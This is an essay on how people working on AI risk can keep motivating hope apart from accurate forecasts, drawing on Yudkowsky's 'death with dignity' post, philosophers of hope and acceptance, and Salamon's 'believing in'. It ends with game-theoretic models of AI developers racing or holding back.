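This chart reconciled Häggström to Yudkowsky's bleak public statements. He came to think that Yudkowsky would do more harm by going along with a more optimistic consensus, because a developer who trusted that consensus might release a system that had looked safe in the laboratory but was unsafe outside it. Häggström still finds Yudkowsky overconfident, but he thinks the most anyone can ask of an expert is an honest judgement, which people can then weigh against those of other experts.

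Experts who inflate their estimates to keep people's spirits up can mislead a government that relies on them. If three experts privately put the chance of solving alignment in time at 5%, 20% and 50%, a government that averages their honest answers gets 25%. If each expert adds 15 points, it gets 40%, and it can't correct the figure without knowing how much each of them added. Any one of them might reasonably think that a few extra points would do no harm. Candour does not fix errors in the original estimates. If the 5% estimate is far too low, reporting it honestly still pulls the average down.

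Researchers still use Olah's scale. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger wrote that there was not much evidence to rule out the Apollo level, though he was somewhat sceptical that alignment was as hard as P versus NP. He thinks that if training away easily detected bad behaviour is enough, the problem is at the steam engine level or below, and he doesn't expect people to fail at that level. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* disputes that expectation, arguing that everyone will probably die even if the problem is easy, unless governments and developers take the danger more seriously. *How hard a problem is alignment* notes that early steam engines worked quite well but frequently exploded and killed people. It defines the steam engine level as only the work of making the engines safe, and concludes that alignment researchers very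 likely won't finish in time.

There has also been good news. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher David Dalrymple finds current models more aligned than he had expected. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, says in the same article that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because the models aren't really superhuman yet. Anyone trying to be accurate has to consider both remarks, including whichever one conflicts with their own optimism or pessimism.

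### Measuring progress in log-odds

Accurate pessimists have a practical problem, which is that their successes are invisible. If the chance of survival is one in 10,000 and a brilliant project doubles it, the figure still rounds to 0%. Yudkowsky therefore proposed measuring dignity in log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio:

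log-odds = log₂(p / (1 − p))

At a 50% chance the odds are 1 to 1 and the log-odds are zero. At 10% the odds are 1 to 9 and the log-odds are about −3.2 bits. Each doubling of the odds adds one bit, however low they start. The brilliant project doubled the odds, so it earned humanity one bit of dignity, and the people behind it have reason to be pleased.

People who disagree about the odds can also use this measure to compare their estimates of progress. One reader of the post gave the example of picking a combination lock in the dark. Learning that the first digit is 3 makes a correct guess ten times as likely, which is about 3.3 bits of progress. Two people can agree on that even if one thinks the lock has three dials and the other ten. Similarly, a research breakthrough might lower an optimist's estimate of the risk from 20% to 10%, and a pessimist's from 99% to 98%. They seem to disagree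 about the breakthrough's importance if the change is measured in percentage points, but in log-odds both are describing a gain of roughly one bit.

Log-odds can be a badly misleading guide to what to work on. One bit raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% in a nearly hopeless world, while half a bit raises it from 50% to about 59% in a world with even odds. Log-odds rank the first gain higher, even though, for eight billion people, it is worth 8 million lives in expectation and the second is worth nearly 690 million.

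From any single starting point, more bits always mean a higher chance of survival, so a person who was certain that the chance was 0.1% would rank sure improvements in the same order by either measure. The two measures can give different rankings when she is unsure of the starting point. Suppose Ines thinks she is equally likely to be in the hopeless world, where the chance is 0.1%, or the even one, where it is 50%. One project would add a bit if the world is hopeless and nothing otherwise. Another would add half a bit if the odds are even and nothing otherwise. The first adds more bits on average, 0.5 against 0.25, but it raises her overall chance of survival by only 0.05 percentage points, while the second raises it by about 4.3. She should work on the second, even if she suspects that things are hopeless.

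Another reader pointed out an odder consequence, which is that learning the truth can be expected to lower a person's log-odds. Suppose the chance of survival is either 0.1% or 1%, and Ines thinks these equally likely, so her overall estimate is 0.55%. If she finds out which it is, her log-odds will fall by about 0.8 bits on average. Someone who strictly maximised average log-odds would therefore pay to avoid finding out, which is awkward for a measure recommended to people who want to face reality.

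The reply to these objections was that log-odds are meant for the short term, and that in the long run the chance of survival itself matters. When the odds are very low, one improvement alone barely raises that chance, but the effects of several may multiply. Starting from 0.1%, ten doublings of the odds bring the chance to about 50%. The last three supply more than three quarters of that gain, but they would add very little without the first seven. This is a good reason to value early doublings, provided that people expect enough later ones to follow. Yudkowsky did not, because he expected a handful of useful projects, then more bad news, and then everyone's death.

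He seems to have used probability rather than bits to decide how hard to work. He wrote that he had fought hardest when survival looked closer to 50%, because effort changes the chance most there, and that he was now trying a little less hard. Ines could similarly count bits to keep up her morale and to talk with people gloomier than she is, then convert them back into probabilities before she spends any money.

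### Does dying with dignity mean giving up?

By Yudkowsky's definition of dignity, a person who gives up loses it. In his post, an imaginary questioner asks whether dignity requires accepting certain death and not fighting a hopeless battle. He answers, "Don't be ridiculous," because that wouldn't improve the odds of survival. Many readers still thought he meant accepting death, which is what people usually mean by "death with dignity."

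The critics complained mostly about motivation, which a definition doesn't address. One commenter wrote that adopting the goal would emotionally amount to giving up, and doubted that anyone with that goal would fight nearly as hard. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts for the sake of argument both the bleak odds and the aim of maximising log-odds, but finds the slogan demotivating and recommends a card player's attitude instead.

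Another critic imagined a man whose mother is starving inside a locked vault. He is not a burglar and will probably fail to open it before she dies. Someone advises him to look for dignified ways to try to open it and not to get his hopes up. The critic thought the man would search less well if he followed this advice than if he simply tried to get his mother out, and that he could keep the low odds in mind either way. A person whose goal is a creditable attempt may be satisfied too soon.

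A defender of the post argued that people who can't bear to work on something that will probably fail may change either what they believe or what they are trying to achieve. If they adopt a false belief, they draw conclusions from it and soon make bad predictions about other things. Replacing the goal "survive" with "improve the odds of survival" doesn't change their beliefs about the world. That seems right, but a substitute goal can cause trouble too, as the vault shows. Whether it causes less trouble than a false belief probably depends on the person.

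Readers reported that the post had opposite effects. A student at MIT wrote that it had persuaded two out of three friends, all about to choose careers, not to work on AI. Another reader wrote that it had finally convinced him to try to solve alignment, because he now saw that he couldn't leave it to the experts. Finding out which reaction is more common would take a survey.

One commenter suggested changing only the word "dignity", replacing it with "heroism" throughout the post. This is useful because it separates the post's estimate from its tone. None of the arguments against comfortable assumptions depends on a gloomy tone, so a reader who hates the slogan can still accept all of them.

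Caring about accuracy also gives pessimists reason to check their conclusions. Secular Solstice's *Dying Outside Part 2*, another midwinter speech, describes despair as a vice of reasoning as well as a moral vice, because each piece of evidence should shift a belief by exactly the right amount. A person who hears one piece of terrible news and concludes that all is lost has shifted their belief too far. Speyer similarly argued that even if an advocate's best model of AI development implies that survival is nearly impossible, the model may be wrong, so her overall estimate should usually be less extreme. He also thought that forced optimism would mean giving up one's commitment to truth.

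### Plans that feel like predictions

Journalists often ask Yudkowsky how he is coping with the end of the world. *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025) gives a longer answer than usual. He thinks the character who goes mad as doom approaches is a boring cliché, and he declines to play that role. He also reminds himself that the end of the world is not about him, and he has simply decided to stay sane.

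Yudkowsky argues that the third method is not a useful belief of the kind Soares once cultivated, although it sounds like one. He settles factual questions without regard to whether believing the answer would be useful, a practice he calls keeping an "epistemic-instrumental firewall". He also rejects "hyperstition", the fashionable idea that people should believe things to make them come true, which he considers a new name for lying to oneself.

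His example is getting out of bed. On the rare occasions when he uses the trick, he pictures himself getting up in a few moments, puts that picture where his mind keeps its plans for movement, and lets it happen. The picture feels like a prediction, but he doesn't try to convince himself that he is likelier to get up than his past mornings suggest. He says the brain uses some of its predictive machinery to control the body, so a plan can feel like a forecast without being one. He treats the picture as a plan and changes it as freely as any other. He stays sane in the same way, by leaving a breakdown out of his plan for responding to bad news. He says that summing this up as having "decided not to expect to go insane" would breach the firewall.

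He concedes that hyperstition can work. People who talk themselves into expecting success may accidentally overwrite the same mental script, and then they do get out of bed. But he objects that people can get this benefit without false beliefs, which is similar to the objection Soares came to have to his own.

The evidence for this is one man's description of his own mind, and he warned that almost nobody would recognise it. Still, the distinction has consequences that other people can observe. Suppose somebody offers him an even-money bet that he will be on his feet within a minute. If the picture in his head is only a plan, he will ignore it when deciding whether to bet and think about how often he has stayed in bed. Ines could test herself similarly, by noticing whether imagining the signing ceremony in the morning makes her less willing to pay for the backup plan in the afternoon.

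## Keeping hope apart from prediction

Homeowners who agree a renovation price with a builder, say $100,000, are often advised to plan everything else as though the bill will be $110,000. They can choose cheaper tiles as a result and still think $100,000 is the most likely figure.

In *Hope and Its Place in Mind*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2004) based his account of hope on this advice. The cautious homeowner acts as if something she fears will happen, because acting on her actual estimate of the odds would leave her exposed if it did. A hopeful person, in Pettit's sense, acts as if something she wants will happen, or has a good chance of happening, because acting on her actual estimate would make her lose heart. She might then stop trying, which would make failure certain. Even when she can't control the outcome, as with a war or an illness, low odds can discourage her from working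 on things she could still achieve.

Pettit saw a second benefit in steadiness. If the homeowner hears that timber has become cheaper, she doesn't reopen the budget. Similarly, Ines's estimate might go from 10% to 8% and back to 11% as news of the treaty talks comes in, while the assumption she works under stays the same. Pettit called this "cognitive resolve" and compared it to having a plan, since someone who has decided to go to the cinema tonight stops deliberating about it. Morton and Paul also wanted to protect people from the ups and downs of evidence, but they did it by making beliefs slower to change, whereas Pettit lets the belief change with every piece of news.

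He also discussed a 10% chance of success, the same figure as Ines's. Many people find such odds depressing, he wrote, and their low spirits may reduce the odds further. If they take heart, they "can give success the 10 percent chance it really has". Hope in this example stops despair from lowering the odds, but doesn't raise them above what the evidence supports. So Ines should know whether her 10% depends on people like her continuing to work. If it does, and they lose heart, the figure is too high.

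Pettit denied that such hope involves self-deception, because a hopeful person can tell herself and everyone else what she is doing and why. He granted that hope has "an element of make-believe", but the homeowner is also pretending in a way, and nobody thinks she has deceived herself.

However, Pettit allowed that a hopeful person may ask a friend not to take her through the evidence, because her hope might not survive it. He thought she could do this without lying to herself. That seems right, but she still hasn't heard the evidence. The homeowner, by contrast, has no reason to avoid learning what the work will really cost. Ines has to decide about her backup plan, and if she has spent a year avoiding bad news, she will decide badly, even if she admits she has been avoiding it. Pettit's kind of hope is compatible with a good forecast only if the hopeful person hears the bad news at some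 point.

Other philosophers doubt that hope involves make-believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Adrienne Martin objects that hopeful people don't usually describe themselves as acting as if the chances were higher. In her view, they accept the chances as they are and consider them good enough to try. If Martin is right, Ines only needs to decide that a 10% chance is worth working for, without pretending it is higher.

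The Encyclopedia also describes an objection to the standard definition of hope as a desire plus a belief that the outcome is possible. Two people can want the same outcome and give it the same chance, yet one hopes for it and the other despairs. This is encouraging for an advocate with a bleak forecast, since the forecast alone doesn't force her to despair. Andrew Chignell suggests that the difference lies in attention, because the hopeful person dwells on the outcome as possible and the despairing person dwells on it as improbable. They would accept all the same bets, but one thinks "there's a 10% chance" and the other thinks "there's only a 10% chance".

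### Belief and acceptance

Pettit cites Michael Bratman for the builder example. Bratman (1992) argued that people's practical reasoning is guided by more than their beliefs. He held that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another, and he distinguished this kind of acceptance from supposition and pretence. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), L. Jonathan Cohen drew a similar line between belief as a passive feeling and acceptance as an active policy. He asked whether a jury's verdict should declare what the jurors involuntarily believe or what they voluntarily accept. Suppose a juror feels sure that the defendant is guilty, but only because of a remark the judge has told her to disregard. She can't stop feeling sure, but she can leave the remark out of her reasoning and vote to acquit.

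Acceptance avoids Williams's objection that nobody can believe at will, because people can decide what to use as a premise. It doesn't fully answer Morton and Paul, who thought it barely coherent to devote years to a goal one expects to miss. But Rioux thinks a serious decision to do something difficult can come with a hope of doing it, and doesn't require believing that one will. Jackson (2020) argues that belief, faith and hope can all play the same role in making a long-term commitment rational, even when some of the evidence counts against it. If either is right, Ines can commit herself to the campaign without raising her estimate, though neither argument shows that anyone can keep up such a commitment.

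Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, considers what it would take to keep accepting a claim one doesn't believe. Beliefs automatically guide what people infer and do, so the person must notice when her real belief is about to take over, block it, and reason from the accepted claim instead. This is easy enough in a small matter. If I accept that an unpunctual friend will be on time for lunch, I turn up on time myself, make no other plans, and try not to think about the times he was late. It is much harder for a father who believes his child is lying about something important and decides to take the child's word in general. The belief could come up at any time, and he will probably fall back on it when he is tired or distracted.

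Soter supports this account with research on how people control their emotions, which she thinks involves the same mental processes. People can keep a straight face when they are disgusted or upset, but this takes effort and makes them worse at other demanding tasks. Those who rely on it in daily life also tend to feel worse. Soter concludes that a person who expects to accept something for a long time and in many contexts may find it psychologically easier to get herself to believe it, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to spend a career "acting as if". She adds that trying to change one's beliefs may not work and is epistemically suspect.

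The comparison with emotions may not hold, because hiding disgust means fighting an unpleasant reaction, while working on a hopeful assumption might be enjoyable. Soter also leaves open whether practice could make acceptance habitual. Still, her account helps to distinguish assuming success for a single task from hoping as an overall outlook, which advocates tend to confuse. When Ines drafts inspection rules on the assumption that there will be a treaty, she is like the person going to lunch, because she can drop the assumption when she closes the document. If she adopted the overall outlook that Pettit describes, she would be more like the father. Martin's version of hope may be the least tiring, since a person who considers a 10% chance good enough has no belief to suppress.

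### Bets and investments

At an early test session run by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches people to reason better, the staff asked volunteers to write down something they believed. Anna Salamon, who planned the exercise, expected predictions that the group could check. The volunteers wrote things like "the environment" and "kindness", and she concluded that they didn't know beliefs were supposed to be predictions.

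Salamon (2024), in *Believing In*, revises her earlier view and distinguishes believing in something from predicting it. A prediction is like a bet on something the bettor can't affect. Believing in something is more like pledging money to a crowdfunding project on Kickstarter, where the pledges help determine whether the project happens. A baker who says "I believe in this bakery" means he is putting his time and money into it and thinks more of both would do good. He can be deeply committed and still not be very surprised if it fails.

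Predicting something and believing in it are subject to different standards. People's desires shouldn't affect their predictions about whether it will be sunny, but wanting a bakery is an excellent reason to invest in one. A prediction can be expressed as a probability, while how much someone believes in a project is better described by how much they are willing to put into it. Salamon also thinks people should often declare what they believe in publicly, because others may be waiting to see who else will join. For example, if enough people at a party say they believe in turning it into a dance party, someone will put the music on.

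Her main example is writing a difficult email, which she sets out to finish in three hours. She uses that target to decide how long to look for a word and whether to rewrite a mediocre paragraph, so that she doesn't spend several minutes on one sentence and then rush the important ones. But the email would take three hours only if the printer didn't break, nobody phoned, and she noticed no new confusion in her own ideas. Many things could delay her and almost nothing could speed her up, so she might actually expect it to take ten hours. She believes in finishing in three hours even while predicting ten, and she thinks the three-hour picture may guide her work better.

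A commenter on *Believing In* objected that "believing in" something is an ordinary belief that investing in it will turn out well, combined with a public commitment. When Salamon tells herself that she will finish in three hours, he called it motivated reasoning because he thought she was tampering with her own predictions to get a result.

The first half of this objection does little to weaken Salamon's view. She says that believing in a project involves a prediction, but the prediction is that working on it for a while as though it will succeed will have good results. Ines can be 95% sure of that and 10% sure of survival. The second half is more serious, and the answer depends on what Salamon does when her estimate matters to someone else. If a colleague asks when the email will be ready and she says three hours rather than "probably tomorrow", the target has replaced her forecast.

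Salamon wasn't always able to keep hope apart from prediction. She learned partly by spending about 20 hours on difficult games, playing to win while knowing that she would probably lose. Eventually she could try her hardest to win regardless of how likely she thought it was. She thinks this had been hard because each missed target hurt her ego. That suggests that some people inflate their forecasts to avoid shame, and that becoming less ashamed of failure might help them more than better arguments about probability.

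Salamon also used to confuse "believing in" with deception, and she proposes a way to tell them apart. A chief executive who wants people to invest in her company, or to work hard for a share of its future profits, has a motive to exaggerate its prospects. She also has a legitimate reason to describe a vision clearly enough that other people can work towards it. Salamon asks whether the executive's words would still have their intended effect if her listeners could see the process that produced them. Investors would leave if they learned that she had made up her sales forecast, but staff might well stay after learning that she had chosen an ambitious plan because it gave everyone something to organise around.

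Ines can use the same test by asking whether volunteers who have heard her speak would keep working if they learned that she puts humanity's chances at 10%. Telling them "I believe in this treaty" passes if they would, while "We're going to win this" fails if half of them would quit.

Salamon's test works less well on what people tell themselves. Soares knew exactly how he had produced the useful false beliefs he described in 2014, and they motivated him anyway. They would pass the test, although Soares now rejects them. The test is good at detecting words that depend on concealment, but someone can be open about how she produced a belief and still be mistaken to hold it.

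### The swimmer and the founders

Soares later gave an example of how he thinks people can get the motivation without the false beliefs. Two swimmers are waiting to start a race against eight others. One has studied the competition and knows she has a 17% chance of winning. The other has ignored the odds and is certain of winning. Common wisdom holds that the certain swimmer will push harder, and that the one who knows her odds is more likely to despair if she falls behind.

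Soares accepts that the second swimmer has something useful, but he says it is a pounding heart, a narrow focus and a sense of conviction rather than a belief. People call this feeling "certainty" because it often accompanies high confidence, and then assume that only a confident person can have it. He thinks the first swimmer can have it too, while knowing that her chance is 17%.

He was vague about how, and said that the answer varies a lot between people. His own method is mostly to leave the feeling alone. When he starts to feel hopeful about something, he doesn't remind himself that it will probably fail, because he doesn't think the odds have any bearing on the feeling. He suspects that many people who learn to distrust certainty in their beliefs also come to find the feeling of certainty repulsive, and so lose something they could have used. Salamon tells a similar story about a friend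 from a school maths camp who used to scoot around the room making train noises to cheer herself up. Salamon was appalled, because she had thought that a truth-seeking person should passively observe her moods. But the friend wasn't making any claim that could be wrong.

False certainty could do a swimmer little harm during a race, because once she has dived in, almost none of her remaining decisions depend on the odds. Ines has to sustain her conviction for years while repeatedly deciding how to allocate money, and those decisions do depend on the odds. Soares also relied on common wisdom for the claim that conviction makes people swim faster. His argument shows that people may be able to feel conviction without believing they will succeed, but it doesn't show how much the feeling helps.

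Julia Galef, who hosts a podcast about reasoning and co-founded CFAR, offers a motive that doesn't require a special feeling. In *Interview: Julia Galef*, she responds to the common claim that entrepreneurs need to be overconfident by saying that Jeff Bezos gave Amazon a 30% chance of success and Elon Musk gave Tesla and SpaceX 10% each. She says they worked hard because success would be enormously valuable and they could tolerate failure. She thinks people overrate the benefits of fooling themselves because those benefits arrive immediately, while the harms, such as an unnoticed flaw in the business plan, come later.

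These founders all succeeded. Bezos alone is enough to refute the claim that nobody can build a great company without believing success is certain, but a sample of winners can't show whether accurate beliefs make people less likely to succeed. Suppose 1,000 founders judge their odds realistically and 20 of them succeed, while 1,000 others are overconfident and 40 succeed. Anyone who interviewed the 60 winners would find 20 who had expected to fail, and might conclude that realism does no harm, even though the realists were half as likely to succeed. The figures could just as easily be reversed, and interviews would still find winners of both kinds. To find out whether realism lowers the odds, someone would also have to follow the founders who failed and the people who saw a 10% chance of success and took a job instead.

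Musk's 10% is also easier to live with than Ines's. Without him there would have been no SpaceX, so almost the whole 10% depended on him. He could picture himself making the difference, which is much harder for Ines, because her year of work shifts the odds by one in a million.

A reader of the interview thought most people find it much harder to motivate themselves to take a good gamble than to delude themselves about the odds. As a graduate student, he had tried to prove theorems, which meant working through many strategies that probably wouldn't succeed to find the few that did. He found this very dispiriting, even though he loved mathematics. This is one person's impression, but his work was more like AI safety research than running Amazon is.

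### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish insists in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* that hope and long odds can go together. He recommends an attitude from the card game Magic: The Gathering. When good players are so far behind that limiting the damage would only make them lose more slowly, they look for their "outs", the cards that could still win them the game, and plan as though they will draw one. Ladish thinks this attitude leads to the same strategy as Yudkowsky's slogan, but he finds it far more motivating because it directs attention to playing instead of dying. He enjoys thinking about how good the future could be, and says this gets him up in the morning.

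Suppose a card player will lose next turn unless she draws one particular spell. Two copies remain in her 40-card deck, so she has a 5% chance of drawing one. The spell will win the game only if she first makes a reckless attack that leaves her defenceless. She should attack, because in the other 95% of cases she loses whatever she does. She gives up nothing by planning as if she will draw the spell.

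Her reasoning works only if she has counted her outs correctly. Commenters on Ladish's post pointed out that Magic players usually know their outs, but nobody knows humanity's. If the player has overlooked another way to win, one that would give her a 10% chance if she defended this turn, then attacking halves her chances even though she feels she is playing to her outs. One commenter wanted the phrase to come with a warning, and suggested that anyone adopting it first imagine somebody repeatedly screaming at them that they will never know all their outs. Another worried that a hundred people playing to a hundred different outs would interfere with one another.

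Ladish had already conceded that his slogan might encourage the comfortable improbabilities that Yudkowsky warned about, and told readers who can't find a real out to keep looking instead of settling for the closest thing to it. He also distinguished convenient assumptions from "things that have to work in order to avoid extinction". Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and he thinks it is legitimate to work on one of them even if the others are unlikely to happen in time.

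That distinction is sound, but people can misuse it because it is easy to believe that a favourite project is one that has to work. It is safer to multiply each project's benefit by the probability of the scenarios in which it helps. Suppose one project would raise the chance of survival by ten percentage points, but only in a scenario that has a 5% probability. Another would raise it by two points across a range of scenarios with a combined probability of 60%. The first project adds 0.5 points to the overall chance of survival, and the second adds 1.2.

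0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points

0.60 × 2 = 1.2 points

Someone who has fixed on the dramatic scenario as humanity's way to survive will choose the first project and do less than half as much good as she could have. She can make this mistake without believing anything false. She may know that her scenario has a 5% probability but have stopped using that figure when she chooses between projects.

In the discussion, Ladish said that he didn't know of any outs. He was working on things that an out might require and hoping that somebody would find one. This is sensible, but it is very different from waiting for a known card, as a card player does, and some commenters thought the metaphor no longer offered much guidance. The metaphor may still be good for morale. Ladish said that a leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant criticism of people's plans had damaged their motivation.

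### "I believe that we will win"

Secular Solstice is a midwinter gathering with songs and speeches, popular among people who worry about AI. In December 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter follows AI news, attended the one in Berkeley, California. He summed up its theme as "I don't think we're going to make it." Both Mowshowitz and Raymond Arnold, who ran the event, believed this. They thought the outcome could easily go either way, but that humanity's survival was less likely than not.

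In the middle of the evening, another sentence, "I believe that we will win," came into Mowshowitz's head. It came from an advertisement for the United States men's football team at the 2014 World Cup, which, as he notes, the team did not win. He wrote that the odds are against humanity, that it loses by default, and that he acts accordingly. The slogan, which he wrote "doesn't care," stayed with him anyway.

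If both sentences are forecasts, they contradict each other. A commenter on the essay pointed to Salamon's distinction, which would make the slogan an investment. "I believe that we will win" is phrased as a prediction, but Salamon points out that people often leave out the "in" when they mean "believe in". How he uses each sentence is a better guide than the wording. He plans around the forecast of defeat, but he doesn't revise the slogan when the evidence changes, and he seems to use it only to decide whether to sit down at his computer again the next day.

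Saying such a sentence together may also help hold a group together in a way that saying it alone does not. Pettit thought that members of a group can rarely be confident, on the evidence, that the others will do their share. In his account, they deal with this uncertainty by making "a ceremony" of agreeing to act as if everyone will, and the group falls apart when they return to their private doubts. A few hundred people singing together about impossible odds is quite close to what he described. He probably exaggerated when he called this hope the only thing that might have kept such groups together, because people also stay for their friends, their salaries and their sense of duty.

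The people in that room had spent the evening hearing that they would probably lose, so none of them would have mistaken the slogan for a forecast, but someone who saw it on a placard easily could.

### Does acting as if leak into prediction?

All these methods require a person to keep an accurate forecast while spending most of her time on something more cheerful. Soter thinks long practice may change her beliefs even if she never intends it to, because what people accept affects what they pay attention to and which evidence they collect. If Ines drafts inspection rules assuming there will be a treaty, she will read about successful inspections and talk to diplomats who want the talks to succeed. She will have less reason to read about treaties that collapsed. Even if everything she learns is true and she weighs it fairly, after two years she will have one-sided evidence and a higher estimate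 of the treaty's chances.

Hope may distort how an advocate weighs the facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schopenhauer complained that hope makes what we wish for seem probable and can stop us from grasping things that matter, though he allowed that it can also motivate the intellect. People often judge how likely something is partly by how sure they feel, so an advocate who works up conviction every morning could start to treat that feeling as evidence.

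The language of "believing in" has its own risks. Salamon introduced the phrase to distinguish investment from delusion, but one reader of *Believing In* came to use it for both. The reader at first thought the idea was dangerous because it might disrupt a community in which people thought for themselves and shared what they saw. Almost two years later, the same reader used it often and found it helpful. As an example, the reader said a friend's ambitious project was more achievable than his colleagues thought, "because he has delusion on his side".

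Ines could detect a leak fairly easily by writing down her estimate and her reasons every month. If the number rises from 10% to 20% over a year and the reasons stay the same, her working assumption has probably affected her forecast. She could also ask for an estimate from somebody who follows the treaty talks but doesn't work on them.

Keeping hope apart from prediction may still be better than motivational optimism even when it works imperfectly, as long as it motivates an advocate about as well. If she tries to hold her estimate at 10% and drifts to 15%, her error is much smaller than if she had talked herself into 60%. She also still thinks her estimate should be 10%, so she has a reason to check whether it has drifted.

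### Who can learn it?

Lawyers show that a limited version of the skill is common. In Soter's example, a lawyer believes the evidence shows that her client is guilty, but she accepts that he is innocent while she argues the case. She doesn't have to accept it at brunch with her friends. Most people can probably do something similar for a few hours if the task has clear limits.

There is much less evidence that people can sustain a hopeful outlook for years while forecasting probable extinction. Soares, Ladish and Mowshowitz report that they can. Salamon mentions two other people who learned something like her separation of targets from predictions, though each thought about it differently, and asks readers for their own experiences. She sees no reason in principle why the separation shouldn't work for teams, but wants to know whether it does. These accounts also come from people who stayed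 in the field. Those who tried to feel hopeful about a 10% chance of success, couldn't, and left are less likely to write essays about it.

People who have managed to keep hope apart from prediction don't agree on a method. Salamon practised with games, while Soares stopped suppressing his hopes. Mowshowitz says that his own techniques work but can't be taught. A commenter on Ladish's post preferred Ladish's slogan for daily use and didn't want to carry grief into every hour of work, but he thought he had needed a period of mourning first. If his experience is typical, someone who has just come to believe that humanity will probably not survive may need time before any of these techniques helps much.

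## Does believing in success change the odds?

Believing in success can make it more likely without making the belief true. Suppose that humanity's chance of survival depends partly on how confident people are that it will survive. Write b for their confidence and p for the true chance:

p(b) = 0.05 + 0.2b

Suppose the chance of success is 0.05 + 0.2b, where b is the probability that people assign to success. The chance is then 5% if everyone has given up (b = 0) and 25% if everyone is certain of success (b = 1). A belief is accurate when it equals the chance that results from people holding it. Solving b = 0.05 + 0.2b gives b = 0.0625, so the only accurate belief is a chance of about 6%.

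Now suppose people talk themselves into believing the chance of success is 50%. The true chance rises to 15%, but their belief is still 35 points too high. If they lowered their estimate to 15%, the chance would fall to 8%, and if they kept correcting themselves, they would end up back at about 6.25%. In this hypothetical case, motivational optimism works as its defenders hope, because raising the chance from 6.25% to 15% saves 700 million of eight billion lives in expectation.

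But the gain of nearly nine points disappears if people who believe the chance of success is 50% decide against a backup plan that would have added nine points. Also, b is the confidence of everyone whose effort matters. That shared confidence may matter a great deal, but Ines doesn't control it. Her year of work raises the chance of success by one in a million, so even if confidence doubled what she achieved, changing her own mind would add only another one in a million.

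The formula also assumes that only belief can produce the extra effort. If Soares is right that a swimmer can feel conviction while knowing her odds, people could work as hard as they would if they believed the chance of success was 50%. The actual chance would then be 15%, and their belief could match it.

James's climber is in a different position, because his confidence makes nearly all the difference. A group could be in his position too. Suppose its chance of success stays at 5% while its confidence is below 30%, climbs steadily to 80% as confidence rises from 30% to 60%, and then levels off. If everyone believes 5%, the chance is 5%, and if everyone believes 80%, it is 80%. Both beliefs are accurate, so the optimists are not ignoring any evidence. (A belief of about 47% is accurate too, but precarious. People who believe 50% have a true chance of 55%, and if they keep correcting their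 estimate they climb to 80%. People who start at 45% slide down to 5%.)

This can happen only if, at some level of confidence, an extra point of confidence raises the chance of success by more than a point. In the first formula, it adds only a fifth of a point. Nobody has measured the effect for human survival, but one this large seems unlikely for most kinds of work. A theorem doesn't become easier to prove because mathematicians expect to prove it. A large effect is more plausible when success depends on people doing what they expect one another to do.

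Even then, Ines can't simply choose the more cheerful belief. If everyone else believes the chance is 5%, it is 5%, and it stays 5% when she alone believes it is 80%. She has to find out what the others believe, or change their minds.

### Racing and holding back

Two hypothetical AI developers are each deciding whether to race towards more powerful systems or hold back. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for the developer making the choice.

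| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Let q be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4q on average, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), which simplifies to 2 + q. Holding back is better when:

4q > 2 + q, so q > 2/3

If both developers think there is a 60% chance that the other will hold back, both should race, because racing has an expected payoff of 2.6 and holding back only 2.4. Each then sees the other race, as it feared. If both start at 70%, both should hold back, and they get 4 each instead of 2. The two cases differ only in what the developers expected of each other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and the passengers on James's train are in one too.

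If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the winner could dominate its rival, racing is worth 2 + 3q. This is always more than 4q, because q can't be greater than 1, so a developer should race even if it is certain that its rival will hold back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Both race and get 2, although both would have got 4 by holding back, and reassuring each that the other will hold back makes no difference.

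A law might give developers a reason to hold back. Suppose a regulator penalizes any developer that races, lowering its payoff by 2, to 3 if it races alone and 0 if both race. Holding back is then better if there is any chance that the rival will hold back too.

Which game the AI race resembles depends largely on what the winner would get. Someone who expects the first superhuman AI to obey its makers may think winning is worth 5 or more, while someone who expects it to kill everyone, including its makers, sees nothing to gain from winning.

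Public calls for restraint do little to settle the question. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that AI development needed to slow down. But rivals in either game could sincerely say this, because in both games each developer prefers joint restraint to joint racing. It would be more useful to know what each company would do if it were sure the other had stopped. Writing that same month in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin thought the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

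Rodriguez (2026) describes those incentives in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. No company wants to slow down first, because while it holds back, its rivals can release better models and win over its customers, investors and researchers. This explains why a company does badly if it holds back alone, which is true in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. She also points out that OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. She reads this as a licence to cut corners, which it is, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would want to cut corners whatever its rivals did. A policy of doing so only in response makes more sense in a stag hunt. The policy is weak evidence that the companies are in one, since a company can write a conditional policy and then break it.

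OpenAI has also slowed down without waiting for others to do the same. Rodriguez reports that in 2026 it paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. A leading company may simply be able to pause for a few weeks without losing much.

A country that slows down alone may lose less than people assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. They learn from American models and from methods that American companies have already shown to work. If the Americans slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to learn from, so the United States would lose some of its lead but probably not all of it. If this raises the payoff for restraint alone from 0 to 1 in the stag hunt,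 a developer needs only a 50% chance that its rival will hold back to justify restraint, instead of two thirds.

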